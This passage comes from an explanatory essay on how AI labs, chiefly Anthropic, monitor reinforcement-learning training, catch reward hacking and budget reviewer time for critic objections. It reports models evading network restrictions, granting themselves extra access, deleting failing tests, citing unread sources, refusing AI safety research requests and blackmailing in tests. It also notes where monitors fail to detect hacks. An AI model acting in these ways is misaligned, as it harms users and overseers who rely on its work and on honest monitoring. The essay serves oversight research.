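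Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the environments, and resumed training. If it had only changed the environments, training would have stopped rewarding the habits, but the model would still have had them. OpenAI's goblins similarly persisted after the reward that encouraged them was gone.

Like the goblins, neither habit would look serious in a single answer, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the two patterns.

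A rollback discards at least the training done since the error began to affect the policy, so the slower the review, the more training is lost. If ten people need almost three weeks to work through 11,400 objections while training continues, the team could lose three weeks of training to an error confirmed on the last day, compared with three days in Anthropic's case. The team might then be tempted to fix the reward without rolling back, which would leave the policy with the habit it learned from the error.

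Anthropic later restarted another training run, according to passages of its August 2026 risk report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One dataset contained examples of bad behavior followed by an honest admission. It was supposed to teach the model only the admission, but a bug made it teach the bad behavior too. An early version of the model was about twice as likely as a comparable version of Mythos Preview to continue harmful behavior that testers had written into its earlier turns. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted from a point before the faulty dataset was used. A critic that read only rewards would have missed the error, because it was in examples for the model to imitate.

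### Review before training and monitoring during it

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes an evaluation process used before training Mythos Preview to find environments that a model could hack and rewards that didn't match the instructions in the prompt. The process led to many repairs, but Anthropic has not measured what share of flawed environments it catches, and knows that some got through.

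During training, automated monitors examined the policy's attempts at tasks, called episodes. Monitoring at this stage can reveal exploits that nobody thought of when reading the environment's code, but the policy may already be earning reward for them.

Anthropic ran the monitors on realistic examples of reward hacking to see how much they would miss. The monitors detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated each of those hacks a severe issue if it had appeared in training. Anthropic originally wrote that it had tested the monitoring itself, but later corrected this to say it had tested only "a key component."

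The 90% refers to kinds of hacks, and a monitor can detect a kind of hack without catching every instance. If it recognizes a hack in a share $r$ of the episodes where the hack occurs, its chance of flagging at least one of $n$ such episodes is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Even if $r$ is only 5%, the chance is 99% after 100 episodes. This is an advantage over checking single labels, since a policy that has learned a hack will usually repeat it. But the formula assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, and a monitor that classifies some behavior as acceptable will miss it every time.

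In Anthropic's test, the monitors didn't reliably detect some cases in which a model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or one in which an AI grader accepted a wrong answer because it was worded confidently. Recognizing the first kind as cheating requires knowing what the developers wanted, and recognizing the second requires knowing the right answer. These cases are also hard for human reviewers.

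Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitors flag acceptable behavior, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether reviewers would be above or below the break-even point. A team planning its reviews would also need the detection rate for unfamiliar hacks, which may be lower than the rate in the test because Anthropic tested hacks it already knew about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how people used some of this monitoring. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

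This review found rare behavior. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the assigned work, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. It gave itself more access than intended in about 0.2% of episodes. It also sometimes deleted failing tests without fixing the underlying fault, or cited sources it hadn't consulted. The review did not establish how serious these behaviors were. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it first let its staff use it, partly because it was unclear how the behavior in training would carry over to real work.

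The summaries are the closest thing in Anthropic's accounts to the written critiques that supporters propose. They describe what happened rather than argue that something is wrong, but like critiques, they give a person something to read and check. Anthropic never compared researchers who had the summaries with researchers who had only the ratings. Most of the benefit may have come from using the ratings to choose which transcripts people read, just as selection may explain much of CriticGPT's success with "flawless" training data.

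Even less is known about the text that came with flags on environments. Anthropic's August account mentions monitors and flags but not written critiques, and doesn't describe what reviewers saw when they dismissed a correct flag. They may have seen only a label, in which case a critique might have prevented the mistake, or they may have read a full explanation and found it unconvincing, in which case more text might not help.

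The monitors write descriptions as well as giving severity ratings. In one case from the April test, a model tried to cheat by using a tool in a way the tool didn't support, and the monitor described this as "wasted / inefficient tool usage." Someone who read that description might have become curious and opened the transcript, but probably wouldn't have if they had seen only a low severity rating.

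### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer with a good monitor could lower the reward whenever the monitor raised a flag. This would need no human time, but it would make the flags much less informative. A policy can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by behaving badly in ways the monitor doesn't flag. In both cases the flags stop, so the developer can't tell which has happened.

Anthropic doesn't train directly against its training monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after release, but it does act on what they find. When a monitor detects a reward hack, staff look for the cause, such as an incorrect reward or a weakness in the environment, and fix it. The policy then learns from the repaired reward rather than from the monitor's verdict.

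Constant adjustment can cause a milder version of the same problem. If a team tries twenty fixes and keeps whichever one produces the fewest flags, it has selected for fixes that the monitors don't flag, even though the flags were never used in a reward. To limit this, Anthropic keeps three kinds of data separate, much like training, validation and test sets.

| Purpose | What Anthropic uses | Role in developing a fix |
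|---|---|---|
| Finding problems | Monitoring and audits | Staff don't adjust a fix to satisfy them |
| Trying out fixes | A small, fixed test that recreates the problem | Staff run it repeatedly while they work |
| Changing the model | Training data unlike either of the others | The model learns from it |

In one example, Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. The researchers showed that these features affected the refusal rate, then corrected the balance without adding any data about AI safety research. Any improvement on research requests therefore had to come from removing the cause, not from training on similar requests.

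This kind of diagnosis is slow. After models resorted to blackmail in some tests, Anthropic took several months to develop fixes. It has deliberately left some other problems alone, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it hasn't analyzed them enough to be confident of a good fix. Faster critics would not remove this bottleneck, but a critique that correctly identified a cause could speed up the diagnosis.

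Keeping evaluation separate from training also limits how critiques can be used. When reviewers use a critic to correct rewards, every correction they accept from it influences training. If the trained model later draws fewer objections from that critic, it may have improved, or it may have learned to make errors the critic misses. A team that corrects rewards with one critic therefore needs a separate check that it doesn't use for corrections.

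Keeping data separate is also hard in practice. In April, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The August risk report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, estimates the rate of training on such episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were closed.

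The company also had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the model's criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The critique brought a process failure to readers' attention, but it was about a report, and no reward changed as a direct result.

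### Ways to save reviewers' time

**Ranking.** A team can have reviewers read the most serious or most credible objections first. Suppose, in the opening example, that the 2,000 highest-ranked objections include 800 of the 1,600 valid ones. Reading only those takes 200 hours, fixes 720 rewards and introduces 240 new errors, which leaves 1,520 errors in total. Reading the other 9,400 objections would fix another 720 rewards but introduce 1,720 new errors, so the reviewers would do better to stop after the first 2,000 even if they had time to read the rest.

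The stopping point follows from their acceptance rates. If an objection has probability $v$ of being valid, reading it is worthwhile on average only when $0.9v > 0.2(1-v)$, so $v$ must be above about 18%. A team can estimate $v$ at different ranks by having experts check a few objections from each rank.

The August risk report gives figures for a strict form of ranking, but they come from a system that monitors how Anthropic's own staff use its models, not from the monitoring of training. According to Mowshowitz, a second filtering stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removes most of the true alarms. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week by hand.

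That tradeoff could work well for rewards. If a filter kept 40% of the valid objections in the opening example and one in 185 of the invalid ones, reviewers would have 693 objections to read.

| What reviewers read | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,000 |
| All 11,400 objections | 1,140 | 2,520 |
| All objections, with a second person confirming each change | 1,480 | 1,096 |
| The 2,000 highest-ranked objections | 200 | 1,520 |
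| The 693 objections that pass the filter | 69 | 1,435 |

The filter does slightly better than the ranking and takes about a third of the time. But the valid objections it removes may all be of one kind, and reviewers would then never learn about a bias that keeps shaping the policy. Ranking by severity has a similar weakness, because habits like the goblins or the notes to "the reviewer" look trivial one at a time. Confidence routing would miss errors that the evaluator makes confidently.

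**Random sampling.** A random sample can reveal errors that a critic or filter overlooks, if they are common enough. The formula for repeated detection also applies here, where $r$ is the share of episodes that contain the fault and $n$ is the number of episodes sampled. The table uses rates from Mythos Preview's training and assumes that the reviewer recognizes the fault on sight.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
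|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code could see the chain of thought | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| Model gave itself more access than intended | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| Model got around network restrictions | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the first fault, if the person checking knew what to look for. An earlier leak affected under 0.01% of samples and would have been much harder to find this way. It was concentrated near the end of training, where mistakes may have more influence on the final model, so Redwood suggests giving such periods extra attention.

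Redwood also proposes a test that requires people to read almost nothing. A program changes the chain of thought in a randomly chosen episode, keeps everything else the same, and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than its normal variation, the code must be using the chain of thought. When someone can specify a fault in advance, a test like this takes less work and is more reliable than a critique.

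A team can also use sampling to check whether its reviewers are helping. Suppose experts re-examine 300 random objections from the opening example, of which about 258 are invalid. If the reviewers accepted 20% of the invalid ones, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the team would have fairly good evidence that the reviewers' rate is above the 14.7% limit. It would learn this from 300 objections, before the reviewers' mistakes spoiled rewards across all 11,400.

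**Reviewing whole environments.** Reviewers save the most time when errors share a cause. Suppose the 100,000 rewards come from 500 environments, with 200 rewards each, and all 2,000 errors come from 20 broken environments in which half the rewards are wrong. With the same accuracy as before, the critic raises about 90 objections in each broken environment and about 20 in each sound one. A reviewer can pick out the 20 broken environments from these counts alone. Reviewing them for two hours each would take 40 hours, plus the time for repairs, and a successful repair also prevents future errors.

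Critiques could be especially useful for helping human review keep pace with training. After reading ten objections from one environment, a reviewer might see that they all describe the same weakness in its tests. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether every objection is valid, so a moderate number of false ones does little harm.

Real errors won't divide so neatly. A critic that misunderstands one type of task will raise many false objections in a sound environment, so a high count of objections is only a reason to inspect the environment. Isolated labeling mistakes won't produce a high count in any one environment, but the policy also learns less from them. A reward model's bias can be spread across hundreds of environments, and finding it requires comparing outputs by feature, as OpenAI did when it searched for mentions of goblins.

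For very large collections, people can review only what is left after several automated stages. When Anthropic searched for further incidents in which its models had reached the internet, it started with about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed 920,000 hours to read them at six minutes each. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it didn't include the set that contained it. Better critiques would not have helped, since the critic would never have seen the transcript.

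### Slowing training to wait for review

If reviewers can't keep up with training, a lab can slow it down. Anthropic did this with its April freeze and again in the summer, when it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until people could review them by hand.

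There is less information about other labs. Redwood Research credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of their rewards, and says it has heard that staff there put a lot of ongoing work into this. A 2026 letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar notes that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it validated safeguards. OpenAI did this after a security incident, so the delay shows that it was willing to put off training for safety, but not how its staff review rewards. OpenAI's goblin investigation was closer to an audit than to case-by-case review.

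Anthropic expects monitoring and preventing reward hacking to become harder as models advance. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. More capable critics should help reviewers, but more capable models will also give reviewers longer and more complicated work to check.

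A lab that waits for review may also fall behind its competitors. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace development, so that a lab that stops to repair its rewards would fall less far behind.
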